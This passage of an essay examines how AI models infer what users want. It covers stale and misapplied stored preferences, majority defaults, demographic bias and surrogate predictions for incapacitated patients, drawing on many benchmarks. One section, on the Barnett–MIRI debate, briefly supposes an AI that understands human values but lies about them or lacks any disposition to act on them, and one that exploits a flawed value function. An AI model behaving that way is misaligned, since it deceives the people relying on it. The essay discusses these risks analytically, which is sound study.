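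The assistant can also mistake its own guess for something the user said. Memory systems often store conclusions drawn from a conversation, and a later reader may not be able to tell them from quotations. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a separate type of error, in which a model invents a preference or attributes the wrong one to the user. Storing the original sentence and its speaker with each conclusion would at least let the assistant check the conclusion against what was said.

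### When they said it

People rarely announce that a wish has lapsed. As a rough model, suppose that a wish has the same chance *c* of changing every month. The probability that the person still holds it *n* months after stating it is then

(1 − *c*)ⁿ

If *c*, the monthly chance that a wish stops holding, is 2% (an invented figure), a statement made 18 months ago still holds with probability 0.98¹⁸, or about 0.70. For a dietary restriction with a monthly chance of 0.1%, the probability is about 0.98. For a passing enthusiasm with a monthly chance of 20%, it is about 0.02. An assistant that deleted every note after a fixed time would lose lasting wishes and, until then, keep using outdated ones.

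Many preferences last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark drawn from about a million records of what real users engaged with, followed 1,554 sustained interests and found that users kept returning to the same category in 77% of them. Counting only sustained interests makes persistence look more common than it is, and returning to a topic is weaker evidence than stating a wish. On questions about expired preferences, the best system scored 79.9%, and its rate of using the outdated preference was 25.7%.

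Earlier research focused on whether models remember preferences. Zhao and colleagues wrote 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later question, and expressed each preference in three ways. They put up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. After ten turns of conversation, most of the models they tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

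A sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences often helped. On questions about restaurants asked after ten turns of conversation, the reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98%, and after 300 turns from 14% to 98%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 7% to 91% at ten turns, but at 300 turns it scored only 5% even with the reminder. The models could often find the preference when prompted, but otherwise ignored it. They all date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

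Remembering everything creates a different problem, because the system keeps outdated statements along with their replacements. Many memory systems retrieve the notes that most resemble the current request, and an outdated note resembles it as closely as its replacement does. *StaleBench* (2026) measured this with facts such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store held both versions, similarity search returned the outdated one 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Sorting the results by date puts the newer statement first but leaves the old one in the results. *HorizonBench* (2026) records when each simulated user last expressed a preference. That date is more useful than the date of the first mention because a person who repeats a wish renews it.

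A later remark can also undo an earlier statement without mentioning it. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says that they have broken a leg. An assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest the bicycle. The researchers wrote 400 such cases and hid each pair of remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. They then tested whether models noticed the change in three ways, with these results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models:

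| What the model had to deal with | Both remarks concern the same matter | The new remark affects the old one indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about whether the old statement still holds | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes it still holds | 30% | 14% |
| An open request, such as one for a commute plan | 71% | 55% |

It averaged 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. The low scores in the middle row show how easily a model accepts an outdated assumption in a request.

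Some of these cases are less clear than the broken leg. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user may just have been on holiday. A new request that assumes the old situation is also some evidence that the situation hasn't changed. A model that checks with the user here deserves more credit than one that confidently picks either answer.

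Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that, as soon as new information arrives, decides whether to keep an old note, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this raised the average score on the team's test from 8.7% to 68.0%. On open requests, which are closest to ordinary use, the system scored only 32% and 43%. The same team designed the test and the system, so the gain needs independent confirmation. But marking the current state as unknown is useful because it lets the assistant stop relying on an old wish before it has learned the new one.

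### What range of cases it covers

A person's wish can be sincere and current but not apply to the task at hand. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that one user may want different responses depending on the task, their expertise and how urgent the matter is. People seldom say when a wish applies. For example, someone who asks for jokes and emojis in everyday chat may not mention that they don't want them in letters to a court.

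Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly that case in *BenchPreS*. They gave ten models the stored profiles of ten users, each with five style preferences, and had the models write formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. The models applied unsuitable preferences in 38% to 86% of cases. One wrote "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" to a bank's loan officer. Forgetting doesn't explain these results, because all ten models could repeat every preference.

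Models that applied more of the suitable preferences generally applied more of the unsuitable ones too. An instruction to be selective cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misuse from 86% to 13% and GPT-5.2's from 41% to 22%, while both still applied about 85% of the suitable preferences.

Everyday situations seem to be harder, perhaps because no familiar convention settles them. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but only one calls for using the preference. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 4% to 18% of pairs, and in 71% to 92% they used the preference in both situations.

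One user in this test drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from prepared replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

Lu and colleagues scored answers strictly. They excluded answers that offered both options without choosing, although such an answer could help when the assistant is unsure, and had a single language model judge the rest. A stricter prompt reduced misuse of stored preferences when models chose among replies, but the misuse persisted when models wrote their own. The results are therefore good evidence that models rely too much on stored preferences, but weaker evidence of how often this would annoy a real user.

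Both tests supplied the preferences ready-made. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires an assistant to learn them from how a simulated user reacts. The four users, modelled on television characters, each have 14 preferences about how they want help, such as how much the assistant may do without asking. Some differ between work and private life. Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months, during which five preferences change.

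Without any memory, the assistants chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, against 45.2% for random choice. Three systems that search a store of past messages or extracted memories did no better. A plain file of notes, which the assistant reads in full each time, raised the figure to 59.2%. With the file, the assistants were right both before and after a preference changed in 25.4% of cases, against 11.2% without memory. But where a preference differed between work and private life, they chose correctly for both in only 14.4% of cases with the file and 21.8% without it.

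In one example, a user asked the assistant to take one task at a time in a private matter. This was recorded in the notes as a general rule, and the assistant then applied it at work, where the user wanted several topics organised together. The user's words were accurate and recent, but the notes left out the setting in which they applied. When Li and colleagues gave the assistants the correct preference directly, the assistants selected it almost every time. Their replies sometimes still went against it, which is a separate failure from not knowing the wish.

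### What it conflicts with

A new statement often conflicts with an old one from the same person. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether stored memories lead assistants astray, counts an answer to such a conflict as correct if it follows the newer preference. That rule works when the user has changed their mind, but not when the new statement is an exception. If Ana says "take the direct flight this time", she hasn't withdrawn her general wish for cheap flights. Lawyers face the same difficulty with statutes. A later law normally overrides an earlier one, but a specific law can remain in force after a later general one. An assistant has to consider how broadly each statement applies as well as which is newer.

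A stated preference can also conflict with what people around the user expect. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built 318,720 scenarios in which one person acts in front of another, and the cultural norm comes from the second person's country. GPT-4o wrote a plausible personal preference that conflicts with the norm. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest should wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The model being tested has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

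In the analysis of preference strength, the models allowed low-stakes preferences, such as those about convenience, in 24.4% of cases. They allowed strong preferences, such as those about health, safety or privacy, in 23.5% of cases, and other preferences in 25.0%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the models gave strong preferences no more weight than trivial ones.

That reading needs some caution because Borah and colleagues sorted preferences by keywords and compared averages over different scenarios. Strong preferences may arise more often where the norm is also strict, which would hide any extra weight the models gave them. Varying the preference's strength within the same scenario would be a better test. The average also hides large differences between the six models, most of which are small models. In one comparison, the share of preferences allowed ranged from 0.8% to 34.2%,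 and some of the study's other breakdowns average only about 15%.

These figures also combine cases that differ in who held the preference. In a separate run with larger models, the models followed the preference in 1.9% of cases when only the person acting held it, in 8.7% when only the other person did, and in 26.2% when both did. The last figure is the most surprising, since the models usually followed the norm even though neither person wanted to follow it.

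People often follow norms too. Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in five countries what they would do in 63 of these situations. The share who would act on the preference ranged from 23% in the United States to 42% in Brazil. A model that allowed the preference a quarter of the time would therefore not be unusual. The researchers treat neither choice as correct.

For an assistant trying to learn a wish, a norm is mainly evidence of what people in that place tend to want. Once the guest has said she would rather start eating, the norm adds little to what the assistant knows about her. It may still be a good reason to advise her to wait, because the host's feelings also matter. A test that makes a model choose between the norm and the guest's preference can't show whether the model misjudged her wish or understood it and put the host first.

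### The cheapest flight and the funeral

Suppose Ana's aunt is to be buried in Porto at eleven on Friday morning. The cheapest flight costs €70 and lands at 9:40 that day, after a 45-minute connection in Madrid. A direct flight on Thursday evening costs €160.

The assistant finds the conversation behind its note. Fourteen months ago, while planning a weekend away, Ana wrote "always get me the cheapest one". The words are hers, and she has since accepted two cheap flights without complaint, so the wish is probably still current. It is much less certain that the wish applies to this trip. She was thinking about weekend trips, so, like the engineer who never thought of lava, she gave almost no evidence about what she would want here. Following the note would also risk defeating the purpose she has just stated, since a missed connection could make her miss the service.

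The assistant should keep the note for ordinary trips and continue to treat price as something Ana cares about. It shouldn't book business class just because she is bereaved. But it should doubt that "always" covers a trip where she must arrive by a fixed time. It can ask her the one thing it doesn't know, which is whether she would pay €90 more to arrive the evening before. A general question about her travel preferences would burden her in a bad week and might only produce the old answer again.

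None of the four labels in Chao and colleagues' system quite fits this note, because it's still valid but may not apply here. If Ana chooses the direct flight, the assistant should store her choice with the reason for it. A new note, "prefers direct flights", would repeat the original mistake, and the assistant would misapply it to her next weekend away.

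## Filling a silence with what most people want

On most matters, a person has told their assistant nothing about what they want. Ana told her assistant to clear out her old photos and said nothing about the three-year-old picture of her passport. Whether the assistant keeps that picture or deletes it, it is assuming something about what she wants. The obvious rule is to assume that she wants what most people in her position want. The assistant needs to know something about most people to follow this rule, and even then the rule misleads when people disagree or when one possible mistake is much worse than the other.

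### Where a default comes from

The most direct way to find out what most people want is to ask many of them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written answers to a question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49%, followed by friendliness and kindness, at 23%. People who asked for truthfulness differed on what they wanted. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49), so the percentages are approximate.

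Surveys also cover only the questions someone thought to ask, and probably nobody has polled the public about passport photos on full phones. A language model can still guess, because its training text includes many people describing what they kept, lost and regretted. But its guesses depend on who wrote that text, and later training changes them.

Social norms can also settle cases where nobody has recorded a preference. A norm is a rule that people in a group expect each other to follow, such as not reading someone else's letters. A norm can still differ from what a person wants, as it did for the dinner guest in India who would rather have started eating while the food was hot.

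Surveys, training text and norms describe people in general. An assistant can often make a better guess about what a particular person wants by looking at how she has left her things.

### What people have already arranged

People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a room is evidence of what its owner wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring preferences from such evidence. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door walks straight through the vase.

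The robot could have reasoned that Alice had been moving around the room for some time before it arrived. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she might well have broken this one by now, so the intact vase suggests that she does mind. The robot can infer much less about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

In the mathematics, the present state of the room, *s*, takes the place of a message:

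P(*s* | *w*) = the sum of P(*h* | *w*) over every history *h* that ends in *s*

A history is one possible sequence of Alice's past actions and their results. The method assumes that she usually chose actions that served her wish *w* but sometimes made mistakes. It uses a prior to search for the wish that best explains the present state, then adds the result to the reward that Alice specified.

Shah and colleagues compared a robot using this method with one that followed only the written reward and with two cautious robots. One cautious robot avoided changing any feature of the room, and the other avoided changes it could not reverse. Such caution was then the standard way to address damage nobody had thought to forbid. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most approaches measured a robot's side effects against what would have happened if it had done nothing.

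| Task | Written reward only | Avoid any change | Avoid irreversible change | Infer wishes from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reach the door without stepping on a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, given no instruction and a basket that already holds two | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
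| Keep a train running on batteries, when the instruction mentions only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train shows how a simple idea of caution can go badly wrong. The robot that avoided any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. When keeping the train running meant using up a battery, both cautious robots counted that as damage and let the train stop. The robot that worked out Alice's wishes from what it saw, a running train and one battery fewer than before, inferred that she wanted the train to run.

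The robot failed on the last task because Alice's usual route never passed the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival gave the robot no information about her wishes. This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had considered other starting points, some of her possible routes would have crossed the vase, and its survival would again have been evidence.

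Shah and colleagues designed these small tasks to show the method's properties, and they gave the robot full knowledge of how its world worked and a hand-made list of features to consider. Even then, the robot drew some false conclusions, such as that Alice disliked batteries. The results show that the state of the world can contain information about people's wishes, but they don't show that a robot in an ordinary house could extract it.

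Ana's phone offers simpler evidence of the same kind. Suppose she has cleared out her photos twice since she took the passport picture, and the picture is still there. It had perhaps a 95% chance of surviving each time if she wants it, and perhaps 50% if she doesn't. The chance that it survived both times is then about 90% if she wants it and 25% if she doesn't. An assistant that started at 50% would now be about 78% sure she wants it. If she has never cleared out her photos, the picture is like the vase that Alice never went near, and its survival isn't evidence either way.

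### When silence is evidence

What people don't say can also be informative, depending on who would have spoken up. Suppose that 10% of dinner guests are vegetarian, that 80% of vegetarians tell the host beforehand, and that nobody else mentions the subject. The share of vegetarians among the guests who say nothing is then

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

The guests' silence has reduced the probability that any one of them is vegetarian from 10% to about 2%. If only one vegetarian in ten spoke up, it would be about 9%, and the host would have learned almost nothing. Vegetarians speak up because they know that a host may otherwise serve meat. Ana doesn't know what her assistant does with pictures of documents, so she has no such reason to speak up, and the assistant can learn nothing from her silence.

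People also leave out what they take for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make this point about their survey, in which people wrote down what came to mind first, in answers that averaged 40 words. Someone who mentions one value may want many others, and people may not mention features that AI systems normally provide because they already expect them. Only 30 of the 1,500 respondents asked for privacy, but that is no reason to think the other 98% would be happy for a chatbot to publish their conversations.

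Silence also isn't a reliable sign that people take something for granted. In the same survey, 22% asked for politeness, which surprised Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale because most chatbots are already polite. An assistant can't tell from silence alone whether something was too obvious or too unimportant to mention, so it needs another reason to believe that the person cares about it.

### The most common wish and the least harmful assumption

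An assistant that has identified the most common wish should not always act on it, because the cost of a mistake matters as well as its probability. Ana may want to lose only the clutter (wish K) or everything older than a year (wish D). Suppose that removing duplicates is worth 10 to her under K, and 4 under D because it frees less space than she wanted. Deleting everything older than a year is worth 10 under D and −100 under K. If *p* is the share of people in Ana's position who hold D, the expected values are:

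- removing duplicates: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* = 10 − 6*p*
- deleting everything: −100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = −100 + 110*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 110/116, or about 0.95.

| Share who want deletion | Most common wish | Value of removing duplicates | Value of deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | K | 9.4 | −89.0 |
| 60% | D | 6.4 | −34.0 |
| 90% | D | 4.6 | −1.0 |
| 99% | D | 4.1 | 8.9 |

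If between 50% and about 95% of people want deletion, the assistant still does better on average by removing only the duplicates. The upper threshold depends on how much each mistake loses compared with the right action. Deleting wrongly loses 110 and keeping wrongly loses 6, so the threshold is 110/(110 + 6), or about 95%.

An assistant needs less certainty about a person's wish when it can make its action reversible. If deleted photos stay in a recovery folder for a month, a wrong deletion might be worth −5 under K instead of −100, and the threshold then falls to 15/21, or about 71%.

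The least harmful assumption may still lead the assistant to act. Leaving Ana's phone full is worth 0 under both wishes, so removing the duplicates is better whatever she wants, just as delivering the battery was better than letting the train stop. An assistant with a cautious default also still has to know about people, since the figure of −100 is a belief about how much they mind losing pictures. That belief may be easier to get right, because people who disagree about clutter can still agree that losing a wedding photo is worse than having too many screenshots.

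Courts face a related choice when a contract leaves something out. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, distinguished two kinds of default rule. A majoritarian default supplies the term that most parties would have agreed on. A penalty default supplies a term that at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to propose a different one before signing. American sales law, for example, fills in a reasonable price when a contract omits one. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which the parties can easily state but a court would struggle to guess.

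A penalty default for Ana's assistant would be to delete nothing that she hasn't named. This would encourage her to name things only if she knew the rule, and people rarely know an assistant's rules in advance. Even without knowing the rule, Ana will notice if the assistant deletes too little, because her phone will still be full, and she can tell it to continue. If it deletes too much, she may not find out until she needs the passport picture at a border. A default whose mistakes are easy to see therefore gives her a chance to correct them. If the assistant can ask her, it can learn her wish more directly, but asking interrupts her.

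### How often most people want the same thing

Assuming what most people want works only if most people want the same thing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, checked this in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions on politics, society and values. It contains 28,763 pairs of a question and a country, from 131 countries. In 56.8% of the pairs, no answer was chosen by more than 60% of respondents. In a subset about health and the environment, the figure was 41.8%.

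An assistant that assumed the most common answer in those cases would be wrong about at least four people in ten. Pollsters tend to ask about matters on which people differ, so everyday wishes may vary less. Hardly anyone, for example, wants their assistant to lose their passport picture. But developers still have reason not to assume agreement on matters of opinion.

People also disagree directly about some features of AI systems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 15% of respondents mentioned how human-like a model should be. Of these, 57% wanted it to be human-like, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. A default can't satisfy both groups, but many respondents suggested a solution by distinguishing what a model should do normally from what it should do on request.

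Small disagreements also add up. If a developer makes five independent choices and each time picks the option that 70% of people prefer, the whole set suits only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of them. Gârbacea makes a similar objection to training on averaged preferences. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways, even though the developer followed the majority each time.

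Language models can understate how much people disagree. A model may give most of the probability to one answer although many real people chose others, an error Wu and colleagues call majority-default collapse. In one of their examples, no answer had more than 30% support, but a model that received only the question and the country still concentrated its probability on one. Its error was 0.169 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match exactly.

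Wu and colleagues reduced this error by having a model write several different points of view for each demographic group, answer the question from each one, and average the answers. In the example, this cut the error to 0.019. Across the whole collection, the method's error was 13% to 25% lower than that of an earlier method that gave each broad community a single point of view. The tests used small open models, so they don't show how much today's largest models make the same mistake.

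Collapse is especially dangerous with a threshold like Ana's. Suppose that 70% of people in her position want deletion, but the assistant believes that 98% do. Its estimate would exceed the 95% threshold, so it would delete everything, for an average value of −23, when removing the duplicates was worth 5.8. The assistant would choose badly even though it had correctly identified the most common wish, because it overestimated how common that wish was.

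### Whom a default misreads

Defaults misread some groups of people more often than others. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on where the person is, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They asked in 12 languages and did not state a country. In the languages other than English, the responses contained the American answer 50% of the time, though that answer was correct for only 26% of the cases in the data.

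In 17.5% of responses, the models gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, which would not have misled anyone. The 6.5% in which the American answer replaced the local one were worse. For example, a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one. In another 8.7%, a model had to choose between countries that share a language and chose the answer that matched the United States. One model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.

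The models also favoured some countries over others within a language. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared too often, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In French, the models underrepresented Haiti, Congo and Mali. Countries with larger populations were generally better represented, and population accounted for about 41% of the variation.

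Some of this neglect follows from guessing what most people want. A person writing in Spanish is more likely to live in Mexico than in Honduras, so an assistant that must guess will disappoint Hondurans more often than Mexicans. The preference for American answers has a different cause. Hardly anyone who asks a question in Korean wants the American answer, so a model that gives it relies on the preferences of the wrong group. More data about what most people want would not correct that error unless the model also learned which group to consider.

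Mor-Lan and colleagues compared some open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The training reduced the imbalance between countries with the same language but increased the share of American answers. The trained models tended to list more answers, and the additions were often American. An assistant on a phone can usually detect which country it is in, which should prevent many of these mistakes.

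Models also make assumptions about who is asking. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions and told them to infer the asker's demographic traits. The questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, contained no clues about the asker. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly described the asker as male, White, urban, well educated and well off.

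Telling a model to guess encourages guessing, so these rates don't show how often a model makes such assumptions in ordinary use. The direction of the guesses is more informative. If similar assumptions about the user influence a model's advice, that advice will suit poor or rural users less well, and they will have no way of seeing why. Panda and colleagues found that models guessed much less when prompts encouraged them to abstain. They also provide evidence that a guessed identity can change a model's answer.

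### Narrowing the reference class

If people in general are a poor guide to one person, an assistant can look at people who resemble her. It might consider what women of Ana's age in Portugal do with old photos, or what frequent travellers do. Choosing the group is difficult because every person belongs to many groups, which may want different things.

Smaller groups also provide less data. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people records two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and five religions. These make 120 combinations, with an average of about eight people in each. A difference between two such groups may be due to chance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the research, therefore warns that finer groups help only when each has enough respondents.

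They also show how a model can predict a whole population perfectly while getting every group in it wrong. In their invented example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts that half the population will say yes, but an assistant using it to guess one person's answer would usually be wrong. Accurate predictions about a country are therefore poor evidence that a model can predict the answers of a person in it.

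*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a person's country, ethnicity, age group, gender, education and political leaning, then compared the models' simulated answers with those of real populations in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, averaged between 0.47 and 0.52 depending on the country, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 0.59 and 0.65.

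Training on survey data didn't reliably help. CultureLLM, which other researchers had trained on such data, scored 0.48 for the United States, compared with 0.52 for the small general model, and it also did worse for India and Brazil. Dey and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns which answers are common but not how people's values lead to them. They trained their own models with explanations that connected each choice to personality, culture, values, moral views and beliefs about the world. These models beat the best alternative by 8.59% on average. Another language model wrote the explanations, which were only plausible stories about each person, so the gain doesn't show that the stories were true.

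These scores still describe populations. When Dey and colleagues tested predictions of which of two responses particular users would prefer, the improvement over the best alternative was 5.19%. Knowing a person's background seems to help a little with predicting individual preferences, at least for models of this size, but people who share a background are still far from alike.

The results of Wu and colleagues support this. Giving each demographic group a single point of view instead of several worsened their predictions for the whole collection more than any other simplification they tried. With several points of view, the error for the groups themselves was 30% lower. People of the same age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity still disagree, so a model that assigns one wish to all of them will be wrong about many of them.

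A person's own history is usually a better guide to her wishes than what similar people want. Gârbacea cites a benchmark, LaMP, on which models that adapted to individual users did 15% to 30% better than models that didn't. If Ana keeps a picture of her insurance card in a folder called "Documents", that is better evidence of what she wants done with the passport picture than the habits of other women her age. Predictions from similar people are most useful when no such history exists, and the stakes are highest when they are made for patients who can no longer say what treatment they want.

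### Whether language models already know the common wishes

Yudkowsky's story of the mother in the burning building depends on a device that contains no information about people. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made part of the problem of specifying human values look easier than people had expected. He was arguing against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, who had long warned that these values were too complex to specify.

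Barnett distinguished an AI system that understands human values from a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. The first may be of little use for this purpose, because it could lie about what it understands or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing the second. If you describe a situation to it, it can tell you, about as reliably as an ordinary person, which outcomes are good and which are bad. He said at the start that he was not claiming MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand human values.

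The best-known reply is that an AI system can know what people want without caring about it. It can predict that people would want the mother rescued alive without being disposed to rescue her. Yudkowsky and others said that giving an AI system the right goals had always been the hard part, and that correct answers to moral questions don't show that anyone has done it. Barnett accepted the distinction. He claimed only that writing down what people value had turned out to be easier than expected, whether or not an AI system would act on it.

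Other critics doubted that a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement would be good enough. A much more capable system searching for the highest-scoring outcome could find strange outcomes that the function rates highly by mistake. The engineer's reward function had the same weakness when the robot encountered lava. On this view, GPT-4's success with everyday questions is little evidence that such a function would remain accurate under that kind of search.

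Both sides of the dispute accept that a language model can report many common wishes. That is enough for Ana's assistant to guess, as a default, that people want to keep pictures of their passports. The studies of collapse and American answers show that a model may correctly report the most common wish but not how common it is or whose it is. Ordinary assistants show a much milder gap between having information and acting on it, as when they recalled preferences correctly but applied them to the wrong letters.

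### Norms in place of averages

Some researchers think an assistant should not rely on averaged preferences, even if it could calculate them perfectly. Tan and colleagues doubt that everything people value fits on one scale, and they argue that a theory of satisfying preferences gives no way to determine which preferences are acceptable. They want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the standards an AI system should follow in its social role.

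Looking for a norm that most people would accept helps when they want incompatible things, because they can still agree on how an assistant should behave. Suppose half of all users want to keep their old photos and half want to delete them to free up space. Deleting half of everyone's photos would average the two preferences but satisfy nobody. Both groups could accept a norm that an assistant must never permanently delete a personal picture without giving its owner a chance to recover it. Those who want to keep their photos would lose nothing, and those who want to delete them would wait a little longer for the space.

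Norms can also protect people whose wishes a survey of users would miss. A picture on Ana's phone may show her neighbour's child, and a norm can protect the parents' wishes even if most phone owners would not consider them.

But someone has to organise the negotiation, and the groups that today's models misread could easily be left out of it too. Doctors and lawyers developed their professional standards over centuries, while general-purpose assistants have existed for only a few years. Standards that don't allow for individual differences would also repeat the problem of designing for an average user. Gârbacea would have models learn each person's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone, which also leaves room for norms.

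An assistant can therefore use a norm and a prediction for different purposes. Even with a norm of recoverable deletion, it still has to guess whether Ana wants her passport picture, using her folders, her earlier clear-outs and what people generally do. Following the norm means she can get the picture back if the assistant guesses wrong.

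## When the person cannot be asked: the treatment wishes of incapacitated patients

If an assistant guesses wrong about Ana's passport picture, she can correct it later. Doctors who guess what an unconscious patient would want may never find out whether they were right, and they may be deciding whether to keep the patient alive. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to make an important decision when it was due.

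Medical researchers have quantitatively compared the three ways to learn what a person wishes. Patients can say in an advance directive what treatment they want. If they haven't, doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative, to decide on the patient's behalf. The surrogate's guess takes the place of the answer the patient would have given. Doctors could also assume by default that the patient wants what most people would want in the same condition.

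Medical ethics has a widely accepted order for making treatment decisions when a patient cannot be asked. Doctors and surrogates should first follow what the patient has said about treatment. If the patient said nothing, they should use substituted judgment, making the decision the patient would have made, judging by the patient's values, past choices and remarks. They should fall back on what a reasonable person would want only when they know nothing about the patient's values.

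### Advance directives

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do can't foresee every condition they might end up in. A man who writes "no machines" may be thinking of a permanent coma. If he later needs a ventilator for a week to get over pneumonia, his directive clearly rules it out, but he probably didn't mean it to cover this case.

A clear wish can also fail to reach the people treating the patient. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes in only 30.2% of cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites another review, which found no evidence that advance care planning, in which patients discuss future treatment with health professionals, made care more likely to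 match patients' goals.

An advance directive has an authority that a prediction lacks. Funer and Hempeler take this point from the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that a directive is both evidence of what the patient wants and a decision that authorises others to carry it out. Suppose a woman has refused dialysis in writing, and a program that has read all her emails gives a 90% probability that she would accept it. On this view, her written refusal still takes precedence. The accuracy of a prediction becomes important when no directive applies and someone has to guess.

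### How often relatives guess right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on a review of 16 studies that all used the same method. Patients said which treatments they would want if they had various imagined illnesses, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, the patient was in a coma after a major stroke, breathing with a machine and unlikely to wake up. The question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped.

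The studies covered 151 scenarios, more than 90% of them about treatment needed to save or sustain life. They included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

The usual remedies did not make surrogates more accurate at predicting patients' wishes. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives appointed by law, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who hadn't. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites two randomised trials that also found no benefit from such conversations. An online decision aid with exercises to clarify the patient's values didn't improve accuracy either.

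Shalowitz and colleagues say they don't know why surrogates are so often wrong. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that surrogates tend to attribute their own preferences to the patient. It also cites a finding that the only apparent effect of talking beforehand was to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know".

Meier and colleagues tested this knowledge in 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave their partner's exact answer. Participants were overconfident overall, but those who felt more confident were more often right.

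The survey also allows a rough comparison with a default. On three questions about specific treatments, people predicted their partner's answer correctly 1.9 times on average, despite decades of living together. In the same sample, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped in their current health, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Someone who always predicted the majority's answer would therefore be right about 2.2 times out of three on average. This comparison favours the default, because it uses percentages from the sample itself and because partners got no point for answering "don't know".

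### A rule about what most people want

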